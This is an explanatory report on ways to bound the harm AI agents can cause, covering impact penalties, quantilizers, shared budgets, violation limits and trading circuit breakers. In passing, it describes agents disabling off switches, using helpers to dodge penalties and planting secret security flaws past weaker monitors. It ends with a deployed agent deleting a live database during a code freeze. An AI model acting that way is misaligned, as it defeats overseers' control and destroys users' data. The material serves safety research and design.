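The formula counts only the money the agent pays out, so it doesn't cover a hijacked agent that emails suppliers' bank details to a stranger. A settlement delay doesn't help either, because cancelling a payment doesn't undo the leak. A company could hold outgoing emails for review, as it does payments, but it can't take back the information once the recipient has read it.

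A small payment can also create a much larger debt. If the agent signs up for software at $400 a month with a minimum term of three years, the first payment is within the $500 cap, but the company owes $14,400. Some financial trades are worse. For example, selling an option brings in money at first but can cost far more later. The cap would have to apply to the whole commitment, but the payment software may never receive the contract.

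A spending cap may not limit harm to people outside the company. Suppose the agent wrongly marks a small supplier as fraudulent and stops paying its invoices. The company's spending goes down, so the cap doesn't apply, but the supplier may be unable to pay its staff. An email wrongly accusing the supplier of fraud also costs the company nothing to send. Capping these harms would require a score for an action's effect on the world, which is much harder to define than a sum of money.

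## Can the size of an action be measured?

Software can count dollars and deleted rows, but most harm can't be counted this way. A cap on the number of actions would block an agent that corrects the spelling of a product name in a thousand files, but allow a one-line email that wrongly accuses a supplier of fraud. A general cap needs an impact measure, a formula that scores how much an action changes the world.

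A simple substitute for measuring an action's size is to label each tool by what it does. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, use four labels: pure calculation, reading, writing that somebody can correct later, and destructive actions, which need the user's confirmation. Sending an email counts as destructive, although it only adds a message to a mailbox. With these labels, an ordinary program can replay an agent's actions and find the ones the agent should have asked the user to confirm. On one set of tests, a small model without special training deleted or sent something without confirmation 94 times.

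Each label applies to a whole tool, so a lunch invitation and an accusation of fraud sent with the same tool get the same label. Training a model to respect the labels only partly worked, because the model asked for confirmation much less often when given unfamiliar tools.

### A penalty for changing the world

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worried that a powerful AI could achieve a harmless-sounding goal in a disastrous way, such as filtering spam by shutting down the internet. Listing everything the AI must not do would never end. They proposed a general penalty instead:

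U = u − μR

One proposal scores a plan as u − μR, where u is the AI's score for the task, R is the plan's impact and μ is the weight on impact. u has an upper limit but R does not, so no amount of success can make up for a very large impact. For example, if u can't exceed 100 and μ is 10, any plan with an R above 10 scores below zero.

R compares the world in which the AI runs with the world in which nobody ever turned it on. To make the second world a real possibility, the signal that starts the AI passes through an unstable gas that has a tiny chance of blocking it. Call the signal getting through X, and the signal failing ¬X. The designers describe the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices in Shanghai. One version of the penalty is

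R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

V_w is one combination of values for all the facts, and P is its probability. The AI estimates both probabilities in advance, so it isn't penalised for accidents that nobody could predict. If it makes a voter's breakfast and the voter's mood happens to swing a very close election, that doesn't count as high impact.

This version can understate large effects. Thirty independent yes-or-no facts have about a billion combinations. Suppose all the combinations are equally likely when the AI is off, and the AI then makes one fact always true. The probability of any single combination changes by only about one in a billion, so R is almost zero. Adding up the sizes of the changes and halving the total would give 0.5, which is much more sensible. Armstrong and Levinstein offer the formula as one option among several and say softer versions might also work.

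Choosing the weight μ is harder. The obvious method is to start with μ so high that the AI does nothing, then lower it until the AI does something useful, but there may be no setting at which the AI is both useful and safe. The designers could lower μ a million times with no effect, and the next reduction could lead the AI to carry out a dangerous plan.

A useful AI must also have some impact. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting its answer from the penalty, which leaves the answer as dangerous as the isolated invoice agent's payment list. They also imagine two AIs aiming a laser at an asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each assumes that the other is off. On that assumption the laser would miss, so each can treat its own answer as harmless. This fails if either AI can detect that the other is running.

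### Relative reachability

Later proposals replaced the billions of facts with a question about options: after this action, what can the agent no longer bring about? Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, define the penalty as

d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′; s) − R(now; s), 0)

S is the set of all possible states of the world, and |S| is the number of states in it. R(x; s) is how easily the agent can get from state x to state s, where 1 means it certainly can and 0 means it can't. (This R is unrelated to Armstrong and Levinstein's.) The baseline s′ is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing. The formula gives the average loss of reachability. The agent's total reward is its task reward minus β × d, where β is the weight on the penalty.

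For example, suppose an agent has to get from the start to the goal of a small grid, moving one square at a time and losing one point per move. A vase stands on the direct route and breaks if the agent steps on its square.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Vase | Goal |
| Empty | Empty | Empty |

The shortcut through the vase takes two moves and the detour along the bottom row takes four. Without a penalty, the agent breaks the vase to save two points.

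This world has 11 possible states. With the vase intact the agent can be on any of five squares, and with the vase broken it can be on any of six. Before it moves, the agent can reach all 11. Once it breaks the vase, the five intact states are gone for good, so

d = 5/11 = 0.45

No step of the detour makes anything unreachable, so its penalty is zero. The agent takes the detour if β × 0.45 is more than the two points saved by skipping it, so β must be above 4.4. The weight β can't be too high either. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette.

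Krakovna and colleagues chose an average because a simpler measure, whether the agent can get back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Their average penalizes breaking a hundred more, but not by much. If every vase is either intact or broken, breaking one rules out half of all combinations, breaking two rules out three quarters, and breaking ten rules out 99.9%. Similarly, if the invoice agent's records have no backups, deleting one supplier's record would carry a penalty of 0.5, and deleting all 3,000 would carry a penalty of just under 1. An agent willing to accept the penalty for the first deletion would have little reason to stop. Giving some states more weight than others, which they suggest as future work, might help.

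### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) measures an action's size by how much it changes the agent's ability to pursue other goals, rather than its access to every state. Breaking a factory's equipment interferes with many goals, probably including the one the designers meant to specify. Penalizing changes in the agent's abilities may therefore protect that goal even if nobody has written it down.

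The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP). Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, write it as

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/N) × Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. For each of N other goals, called auxiliary goals, Q_i(s, a) is how well the agent could do at goal i after taking the action, and Q_i(s, ∅) is how well it could do after doing nothing for one step. The penalty is the average difference between these two values across the auxiliary goals, multiplied by a weight, λ. The 2019 version also divides by the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so the goals' units don't matter.

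The grid example uses two auxiliary goals. One is to stand in the bottom right square with the vase intact, and the other is to stand in the bottom middle square whether or not the vase is intact. Each goal's score is 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of moves still needed, or 0 if the goal has become impossible.

If the agent stays at the start, it needs three moves for the first goal and two for the second, so the scores are 0.970 and 0.980. If it steps on the vase, the first score falls to 0 and the second rises to 0.990, because the agent is now one move away. The penalty for that step, before multiplying by λ, is

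(0.970 + 0.010) / 2 = 0.49

If the agent instead steps down from the start, it gets one move closer to both goals. Each score changes by about 0.01, and so does the average. The table shows the total penalty for each route.

| Route | Moves | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the vase | 2 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Around the vase | 4 | 0 | 0.04 |

A λ above 4.4 makes the detour worthwhile, about the same as the β needed before. But AUP also slightly penalizes ordinary movement. If the scores fall faster with distance, at 0.9ⁿ, the totals become 0.45 for the shortcut and 0.38 for the detour, so breaking the vase is penalized only a little more than walking around it. Turner and colleagues saw the same problem in their experiments when they gave future rewards less weight.

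The choice of goals matters too. If the invoice agent had one auxiliary goal for each supplier's record, the penalty would be about 1/3,000 of the maximum for deleting one record and the full maximum for deleting all of them. This scale is much better than relative reachability's, but only because somebody chose goals that match what the company wants to protect.

AUP penalizes gains in ability as well as losses. A penalty on losses alone would allow an agent to disable its off switch, after which it can do better at almost every goal because it stays on.

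### Compared with what?

Both formulas compare the agent's action with doing nothing, but "doing nothing" can be defined in several ways, and the wrong definition can make an agent behave worse than it would with no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in simple grid environments. These and the other pre-2025 experiments described here are now of historical interest, because the agents learned by trial and error in small artificial worlds and none was a language model.

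In one grid, a conveyor belt carried sushi to a hungry customer. When the baseline was the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counted as a change, so agents with a relative reachability or AUP penalty took the sushi off the belt. An agent with no penalty mostly left it alone.

The next option is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to take the sushi but causes another problem, called offsetting. In a second grid, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so the rescued vase kept counting as a change. Agents with a discounted relative reachability penalty (one that also counts how long it takes to reach a state) collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt to break.

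The solution that worked in both grids compares each action with doing nothing for that step only. After the rescue, the intact vase becomes part of the new baseline, so the agent gains nothing by breaking it. A drawback is that an agent that opens a door also gains nothing by closing it again.

Comparing single steps can also miss delayed effects. Turner and colleagues give the example of an agent that can disable its off switch two steps before shutdown. If it does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so disabling it now and waiting look almost equally good for the auxiliary goals. With their usual settings and staying on as the only auxiliary goal, the penalty for disabling the switch is 1, whereas comparing with an actual shutdown would give 250. To catch such effects, they simulate several steps of inaction after each option and compare the results, which requires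 a good model of the world.

Doing nothing can be harmful. The invoice agent could ruin a small supplier by not paying it and receive no penalty. Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar problem with a car on a winding road. If the car does nothing, it crashes, so spilling coffee over the seats adds no penalty by comparison. They suggest using a sensible default as the baseline instead, such as following the road, but say that it is hard to define one for every task. A default is easier to define for a single known job. The company could make "pay approved invoices on the due date" the baseline, so that failing to pay would count as a change.

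### Early tests of AUP

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in 2019 on five small grids. The agent had to avoid pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its off switch, breaking a vase it had just rescued, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. An agent with no penalty failed the first three tests. Relative reachability, using a baseline in which the agent had never acted, failed the off-switch and vase tests. AUP passed all five even though its auxiliary goals were random, and five such goals were enough in the crate test.

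But the agent that passed every test had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version without a model failed the off-switch test. Turner and colleagues also expected relative reachability to pass if it used the same baseline and counted gains as well as losses, so the result is better evidence for those two choices than for AUP as a whole.

The 2020 tests used SafeLife, a game with billions of possible states in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agent earned points for building or removing certain patterns. The researchers also measured how much it disturbed the green patterns, though nobody had told it to leave them alone. This time AUP used one auxiliary goal, which a small neural network generated from random exploration.

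| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

These are good results for a method with no information about which cells mattered. A cruder penalty on every changed cell caused fewer side effects in two of the four tasks, but the agent with this penalty usually earned no reward on the task with random new cells. Turner and colleagues also found that four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of the 2019 result, and they did not know why. The agent stopped moving when λ was high enough.

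### Helpers and hidden states

An agent could try to get around a penalty by creating a helper, such as a second program that does the damage. AUP measures only the agent's own ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, so the agent may incur very little penalty for a helper that leaves that ability unchanged. The problem is worse when each action is compared only with doing nothing at that step. Once the helper is running, it will act in either case, so its effects cancel out.

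Simulating further ahead would let the penalty include some of the helper's effects when the agent creates it, but only those that change the agent's own prospects. Turner and colleagues accept that distant effects may not show up in the auxiliary goals. Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline handles helpers better because the helper wouldn't exist without the AI, so everything the helper does counts. But their AI calculates its own penalty, and they worry that it might alter the code that does so. Blocking the invoice agent from starting new programs, or making any helper share its budget, would be simpler.

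Osogami raises the more basic objection that existing impact measures work only in fairly simple environments, such as grids, because they need to observe the state of the world. Nobody can list the states of a company's email or work out which of them an agent could still reach. This is one of his reasons for limiting the number of actions an agent takes without supervision, since the agent's actions are always visible. But counting actions brings back the original difficulty, because it treats the accusation of fraud like any other email.

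Turner and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a few goals related to the task might be enough when the agent sees only part of the world, but they had not tested this by 2020. *Low-impact agency*, a 2023 review of the field by Naiff and Goel, still called a formal definition of low impact "elusive".

### Quantilizers

Another way to limit risk, which doesn't require measuring impact, is to make the agent's choices resemble ones that people already trust. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a method for this called a quantilizer. MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), describes the kind of failure she had in mind, in which an AI tries to make as much money as possible on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash.

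A quantilizer chooses an action in four steps:

1. Start with a trusted distribution of actions, such as the decisions that experienced clerks make and how often they make them.
2. Rank the actions by how well they should do at the task.
3. Keep the top fraction q of the distribution and discard the rest.
4. Choose at random from what remains, in the original proportions.

Step 3 removes most actions, and step 4 makes each of the others at most 1/q times as likely as before. If harm is never negative, its average can't rise by more than the same factor:

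expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution

With q = 0.01, the factor is 100. If the clerks' decisions cause an average of $3 of harm each, the quantilizer's decisions cause an average of at most $300 each. The bound covers kinds of harm that nobody has thought of, provided they are rare among the clerks' decisions.

Suppose a clerk is equally likely to choose any of 10,000 plans, one of which would ruin the company but appears to be the most profitable. The clerk would choose that plan once in 10,000 times. An agent that always takes the best-looking plan would choose it every time. A quantilizer that picks at random from the 100 best-looking plans would choose it 1% of the time, which is 100 times the clerk's rate and may still be far too high.

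A larger q gives a tighter bound but a less effective agent, and at q = 1 the agent just imitates the clerks. Even at q = 0.01, its choice is only about as good as the best of 100 ideas from the clerks. That would be enough for paying invoices but not for discovering a drug that no human chemist would think of.

The factor can also grow over a series of choices. If a disaster requires three particular decisions in a row, and the agent quantilizes each one separately with q = 0.01, the disaster can become a million (100³) times as likely. Choosing the whole plan at once keeps the factor at 100, but then the designer needs a trusted distribution of whole plans. The bound is also of little use if the clerks' own decisions carry a small chance of enormous harm, because the average harm is then large even before it is multiplied.

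### Adjusting the penalty as the agent works

A 2026 method returns to the AUP formula and addresses two of its problems, the choice of λ and the need to know the state of the world. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary goals with overseers, which can be anything that gives an action a number. In their main tests, the overseers are small language models. The agent picks the action with the highest value of

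U(s, a) − λ × Σ |q_i(s, a) − q_i(s, a₀)|

U is the agent's own score for the action, q_i is overseer i's score, and a₀ is a safe fallback, such as doing nothing or asking a person. After each action, the system finds out whether it caused a violation and adjusts the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (ℓ − α)

ℓ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, α is the violation rate that the designer will accept, and η sets the size of the adjustment. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a violation raises λ by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen safe actions therefore cancel one violation, which is a rate of one in 20, or 5%.

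Overman and Bayati prove that after n actions

violation rate ≤ α + ((λ_max − λ₀)/η + 1) / n

λ₀ is the starting weight, and λ_max is the weight at which the agent would always choose the fallback. If λ₀ is 0 and λ_max is 3, the guaranteed limit after 300 actions is 5% + 11/300, or about 8.7%, and it approaches 5% as the agent continues. The proof holds even if an adversary chooses the situations. It does require the fallback to be safe, and the overseers to give every other action a different score from the fallback. If they all scored a harmful action the same as the fallback, no weight would stop it.

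The first test used 300 real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench Lite. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three solutions to each problem, one each at high, medium and low effort. Half the time, on average, it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the high-effort solution. Ten copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each solution after seeing four random files from the project. The low-effort solution was the fallback.

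| Method | Solutions with a planted flaw | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always low effort | 0% | 12.0% |
| Calibrated, 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| Calibrated, 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| Calibrated, 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always high effort | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The flaw rate stayed near or below the target, so the weaker models did constrain the stronger one. The benefit was small, however. At the 5% target, the system accepted 15 flawed solutions and solved only seven more problems than the fallback, a trade-off few companies would accept. The medium-effort solutions never had planted flaws, so always choosing them would also have been safe, but the main comparison omits that option.

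The method worked well under sudden change. When the chance of secret instructions jumped from 20% to 80%, its flaw rate at the 5% target was 6.1%, compared with 18.2% for a system in which the overseers voted and the threshold also adapted.

The second test used text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting people. In *Hero of Kendrickstone*, an agent with no penalty committed avoidable violations at a rate of 21.5% and scored 54.0. With a 15% target, the rate fell to 12.7% and the score was about the same, 55.5. In *Pendragon Rising*, a 10% target cut the rate from 30.0% to 8.2% but also lowered the score from 435 to 332.

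Overman and Bayati also compared their method with AUP at a fixed λ, in a grid where the agent had to cross an area without harming animals that were common in summer and scarce in winter. At almost the same violation rate, about 23%, their calibrated agent scored 70 and AUP scored 62. In one winter comparison, AUP waited 33 steps in a row although there were few animals to harm. The calibrated agent explored almost twice as many squares but did nearly three times as much harm.

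Using overseers partly answers Osogami's objection, since a language model can score an email without a list of every possible state of the company. But the guarantee limits how often violations happen, not how bad they are. If the invoice agent sent 1,000 emails with a 5% target, 50 of them could be violations, and the guarantee would be the same whether all 50 were rude replies or one contained every supplier's bank details. The system also has to learn about each violation afterwards to adjust. Overman and Bayati say the method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes and should work alongside checks on individual actions.

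## Can many small permitted actions add up to a large one?

Many small permitted actions can add up to a large one when the only limit is on each action. A daily spending cap with a running total prevents this for one agent, but it doesn't limit what a group of agents can do together. A company with fifty agents may have nothing that adds up their fifty totals. The danger is greater than with fifty employees, because agents work quickly and in parallel, and copies of the same model that read the same message are likely to react in the same way at the same time.

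### Fifty purchasing agents

*The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. An agent can place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it orders. The company can tolerate a loss of $250,000 over a trading day. For most of the day, the agents order independently. Then a supplier's price alert reaches all of them, and for a twentieth of the day each agent is 100 times as likely to place an order.

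The company could recover an average of 75% of an order's value, leaving a residual loss of 25%. The settings imply about 24 orders in the normal part of the day and 125 during the alert. At a typical $15,000 each, well under the $50,000 limit, those orders total $2.2 million, with a residual loss of about $560,000.

The simulation gave a similar result. With only the limits on each agent, the loss exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs, averaging 2.4 times the tolerance. The loss grew with the number of agents. It stayed within the tolerance with ten agents, but was 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times, or about $12 million, with 1,000. The multiple of 48 rests on the harsh assumption that a company with 1,000 agents can tolerate no more loss than a company with ten.

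Mohammadi then gave all the agents one shared budget and deducted from it before each order. The loss stayed within the tolerance in every run, regardless of the number of agents, and averaged 48% of the tolerance.

The simulation used no AI model. Its agents ordered at random, with probabilities that Mohammadi assumed, so it can't show how often real agents would all buy at once. To check that assumption, Mohammadi analysed 38,452 records of AI agents working on two public benchmarks. In one of them, each planted instruction reached agents working on different tasks. On average, 84% of the agents that received the same instruction took the same outside action, such as sending or paying something. For the least effective instruction, the figure was 48%. This is good evidence that one attack can affect many agents in the same way, at least in tests.

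### Reserve, confirm and cancel

Mohammadi calls the shared account an irreversibility budget. Each action uses up some of it according to the action's residual loss, so a draft order that the company can cancel uses much less than a signed contract. Nobody knows the residual loss in advance, so the software deducts a cautious estimate, which the true loss should exceed only 5% of the time. In the simulation, the estimate was 52% of the order's value.

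An order for $20,000 would go through these steps:

1. **Reserve.** Trusted software outside the agent calculates the charge, $10,400. It checks that the charge fits within the remaining budgets of the agent, its workflow and the whole company. If it does, the software sets the amount aside in all three at once. If any of them is short, it refuses the order.
2. **Confirm.** When the order goes through, the software records the reserved amount as spent.
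3. **Cancel.** If the order falls through, or the company gets its money back, the software returns the charge to the budgets.

Suppose other agents have already used or reserved $243,000 of the company's $250,000. The software refuses the $20,000 order because only $7,000 is left, even though the order is well within the agent's own limit.

The average loss was only 48% of the tolerance because the software cautiously charged 52% of each order against the budget, while the company lost an average of 25%. A fully used budget of $250,000 therefore meant a real loss of about $120,000.

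A budget that charges by type of action also allows more work than a simple cap on the total value of orders. On a mixture of refundable and final purchases, the budget let through 1.8 times as much value as the cap. This ratio fell to 1.2 as the types became more alike.

The simulation didn't test the full cycle of reserving, confirming and cancelling, and it left out refunds. In a separate timing test, reserving and confirming took 2.6 millionths of a second. That test ran on one computer and kept everything in memory. A real system would be slower because it would have to save its records and coordinate several machines.

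### Split orders and late alarms

An attacker can get around a per-order limit by splitting a large order into smaller ones. Mohammadi simulated agents that worked together to move $1.5 million in small pieces. Per-agent limits let all of it through, and the loss reached 3.9 times the tolerance. A budget shared across the agents let through $459,000, however small the pieces were, because ten orders of $1,000 use as much of the budget as one order of $10,000.

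At a charge of 52%, the attacker still used $239,000 of the $250,000 budget, which left almost nothing for the honest agents. A further rule that limited each spender to 5% of the budget cut the attacker's total to $200,000.

A simpler alternative is a circuit breaker, which stops every agent when total losses reach a set level. In the simulation, losses exceeded the tolerance by 3% when the circuit breaker registered each loss instantly. With a delay of 50 time steps, as long as the whole rush of orders, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance. That is barely better than having no shared limit, because most of the orders had gone out before the circuit breaker stopped any agents.

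### What the budget costs, and wrong prices

The shared budget let through all the routine orders before the price alert but only 14% of the orders after it. Some of the refused orders may have been good, since it makes sense to buy before a price goes up. Once the agents had spent the budget, ordinary orders also had to wait until it refilled. Letting a person approve up to 50 exceptions allowed 93% of the orders after the alert to go ahead, and added $75,000 of risk that the company had knowingly accepted. Doubling the budget also let more orders through, but the loss exceeded the tolerance in up to a third of runs.

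A more serious weakness is that the budget relies on correct charges. Mohammadi tested several ways in which they could be wrong.

| Problem with the charges | Runs in which the loss exceeded the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Half the correct amount | 32% |
| Attackers label final transfers as refundable | 77% |
| The price alert also cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, but the software corrects the charges after five time steps | 39% |

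The drop in recovery is the hardest of these to prevent. If fifty agents buy from the same supplier and it goes bankrupt, all fifty refunds fail together. The average loss on an order rises to 75% of its value, but the software still charges the account only 52%, so the account shows money left when the real loss has passed the limit. The software has to detect the change quickly, because correcting the charges after ten time steps worked no better than never correcting them.

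Charging too much is safer but can make the agents useless. At four times the correct charge, only 5% of the proposed value went through. Mohammadi thinks the main unsolved problem is how much to charge for losses that occur together. A company would probably have to start with high charges and lower them as it learned what it could recover.

### A limit on detected violations

Software can also count broken rules and stop the agent when there are too many. Wu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Does Not Compose*, calculate how much this can guarantee for an agent that works unattended and finds its own tasks. Suppose the run stops once the software has counted B violations, and the agent can take at most m irreversible actions between one check and the next. Then

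detectable violations ≤ B + m − 1

If the run continues after a check, the software has counted at most B − 1 violations. The agent can then take at most m more actions before the next check, all of which could be violations. With B = 3 and m = 5, the limit is 2 + 5 = 7.

The limit is the same whether the run lasts an hour or a year. It doesn't depend on an AI model's judgement, because "detectable" means a fixed rule can recognise the violation, for example when an action is outside the agent's approved scope. But the count must never go down, and it must be kept across restarts, as a token bucket's must.

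Some violations break no fixed rule, such as paying a forged invoice that looks genuine. Wu and colleagues rely on a second AI model to catch these, and can limit them only on average. Suppose this checker reviews each batch of up to m actions and has at least a probability δ of catching a batch that contains such a violation, which stops the run. On average, at most 1/δ of these batches occur before the checker catches one, so

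average number of undetectable violations ≤ m/δ

With m = 5 and δ = 0.25, the average is at most 20, but a single run can have up to a 32% chance of reaching 25 or more. If the checker always misses some kind of violation, δ is zero and there is no limit. Wu and colleagues assume a minimum δ in their proof, and a company would have difficulty measuring it for attacks nobody has tried yet.

Both limits count violations regardless of size. A company could also cap each payment. With a cap of $500, for example, seven detectable violations would cost at most $3,500.

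### Limits on automated trading

Stock markets have dealt with fast automated orders for much longer. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, adopted its Market Access Rule in 2010. Its *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) gives an example of the danger. A faulty program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. Each order is worth only $6,000, but if nobody notices for two minutes, the program sends 120,000 of them, worth $720 million.

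Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 240.15c3–5* (2011), a broker's controls must reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a total credit or capital limit set in advance. They must also reject orders that are too large or badly priced, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. At the time, some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange with no checks, or trusted customers to check their own. The rule requires the broker to control the financial limits directly, for much the same reason that an AI agent shouldn't enforce its own cap. It doesn't set numerical limits, so each broker has to choose appropriate ones.

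Knight Capital, a broker responsible for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because it had no working limit of this kind. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives the findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied. Knight used a program called an order router to divide customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the markets. A technician updated seven of the router's eight servers but missed the last, which still contained old code. That code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 and never retested the code.

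When the market opened, new orders activated the old code, which traded without stopping. In 45 minutes the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades averaging about 100 shares each, leaving Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions.

Knight had several controls that checked orders before they reached the router, but none that adequately checked the orders leaving it. Knight had also set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to the software that sent orders. At that morning's average rate, the unwanted positions would have passed $2 million in about a second.

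The staff had to watch for trouble on a screen that showed trades only after they happened, gave no automatic alerts and didn't display the limits. Senior staff saw the positions growing but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too. Ninety-seven automated emails had mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody had acted on them.

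Knight was already subject to the Market Access Rule, and its own staff had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied. A legal duty to have a cap therefore doesn't guarantee that the cap works. A company needs to test the cap, for example by sending a harmless order that exceeds the limit and checking that the software rejects it.

Knight's loss is strong evidence that missing limits are dangerous, but the evidence that working limits prevent losses is weaker. In its 2010 document, the SEC described the benefits it expected but didn't measure any, and it is hard to count the accidents that software prevented by rejecting orders. The case for such limits rests mostly on simple arithmetic, which is fairly convincing here because a program that can't send orders past a total limit can't lose hundreds of millions of dollars through many small orders.

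### Market-wide trading halts

A limit on each broker doesn't stop many brokers from selling at once, so stock exchanges also have market-wide circuit breakers, which pause all trading after a large fall in prices. US exchanges introduced them after October 1987, when a leading share index fell 22.6% in a day. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by the exchanges and the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes the current rules. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. A 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. The 15-minute pauses don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day.

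Exchanges have had trouble choosing the triggers. In 1997, a fall of only about 4.5% stopped trading. The industry later considered that threshold too sensitive, so the exchanges raised the first trigger to 10%. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, prices dropped about 9% and recovered within minutes without setting off the circuit breaker. The exchanges then lowered the trigger to 7%.

The new trigger stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The MWCB Working Group found that the halts worked as designed and that price swings shrank once trading resumed. The index still fell further after each halt, but never reached the 13% trigger. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, from the World Federation of Exchanges, a trade group, also reports that the halts helped. Both studies come from organisations with an interest in the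 answer, and neither can show what would have happened without a halt.

Independent research is less favourable. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a mathematical model and market data to argue that price swings grow sharply as the market nears a trigger, which makes a halt more likely. This is called the magnet effect. One explanation is that traders hurry to sell before trading stops. The Working Group looked for the effect at the 7% and 13% triggers and found no evidence of it.

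China's experience supports the critics. According to MIT Sloan, China chose a 5% trigger, which halted trading on two of its first four days, and soon abolished the system. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and that trading took longer to settle on a price. Other countries still use circuit breakers often. The Korea Herald's *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) reports that South Korea's exchange stopped trading for 20 minutes on 6 November, the tenth halt of the year, after its main index fell more than 8%.

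These results transfer only loosely to AI agents. A pause gives traders time to think, but a group of faulty agents would probably resume the same mistake after 15 minutes unless somebody had fixed the cause. The magnet effect may have a counterpart, since agents that can see a shared budget running out may hurry to spend it before the others do. Limiting each agent's share, as in Mohammadi's simulation, would give them less reason to hurry.

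### Twenty invoice agents

Suppose the company starts running 20 copies of its capped invoice agent, each with the same limits of $500 a payment and $5,000 a day. Together they can pay out $100,000 a day. They can do so almost at once, because each copy's token bucket allows ten payments in a row, and 20 × 10 × $500 = $100,000.

An attacker who wants $60,000 can send 120 forged invoices for $500 each. A single agent would need 12 days to pay them all, which gives the clerk a reasonable chance of noticing, but twenty copies could pay them in minutes.

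The company could divide the original $5,000 among the copies, but each would then have $250 a day, too little to pay a $500 invoice. A shared cap of $5,000 would limit the theft, but it would also block most genuine payments if the copies handle $60,000 worth a day.

An irreversibility budget would distinguish between the payments. Suppose the company can tolerate losing $10,000 a day. The payment software counts 10% of a payment to an established supplier against that budget, because the supplier will usually return an overpayment, and 100% of a payment to a new account. The $60,000 of genuine payments uses $6,000 of the budget. The remaining $4,000 covers eight forged invoices, and the software refuses the other 112.

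If the forged invoices arrive first, however, 20 of them use up the whole budget and no genuine supplier gets paid that day. The company could prevent this by capping payments to new accounts at $2,000 of the budget, which would limit the theft to four payments.

Each payment must also be charged to the budget at the correct rate. If the attacker's account counts as an established supplier, each forged payment uses only $50 of the budget. The $4,000 left after the genuine payments then covers 80 forged ones, which would let the attacker steal $40,000. The payment software should use the company's own payment history, not the agents' labels, to decide whether an account belongs to an established supplier.

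The copies also have to share a limit on violations. If each of 20 copies stops after three detected violations and the software checks its payments after every five, each copy can make seven bad payments, or 140 in total. If the software instead keeps one count for all the copies and checks each payment before starting the next, all 20 stop after a total of three bad payments.

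## What have accidents with deployed agents shown?

Agents in ordinary use have deleted databases, given away money and run up unexpected bills. These accidents are better evidence about everyday work than the break-ins during AI companies' security tests, because nobody had told the agents to attack anything. Most of the accidents were also simpler than the break-ins. In the two best-documented cases, an agent doing routine programming could reach a live database it didn't need for its task.

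### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since nothing blocked the deletion.

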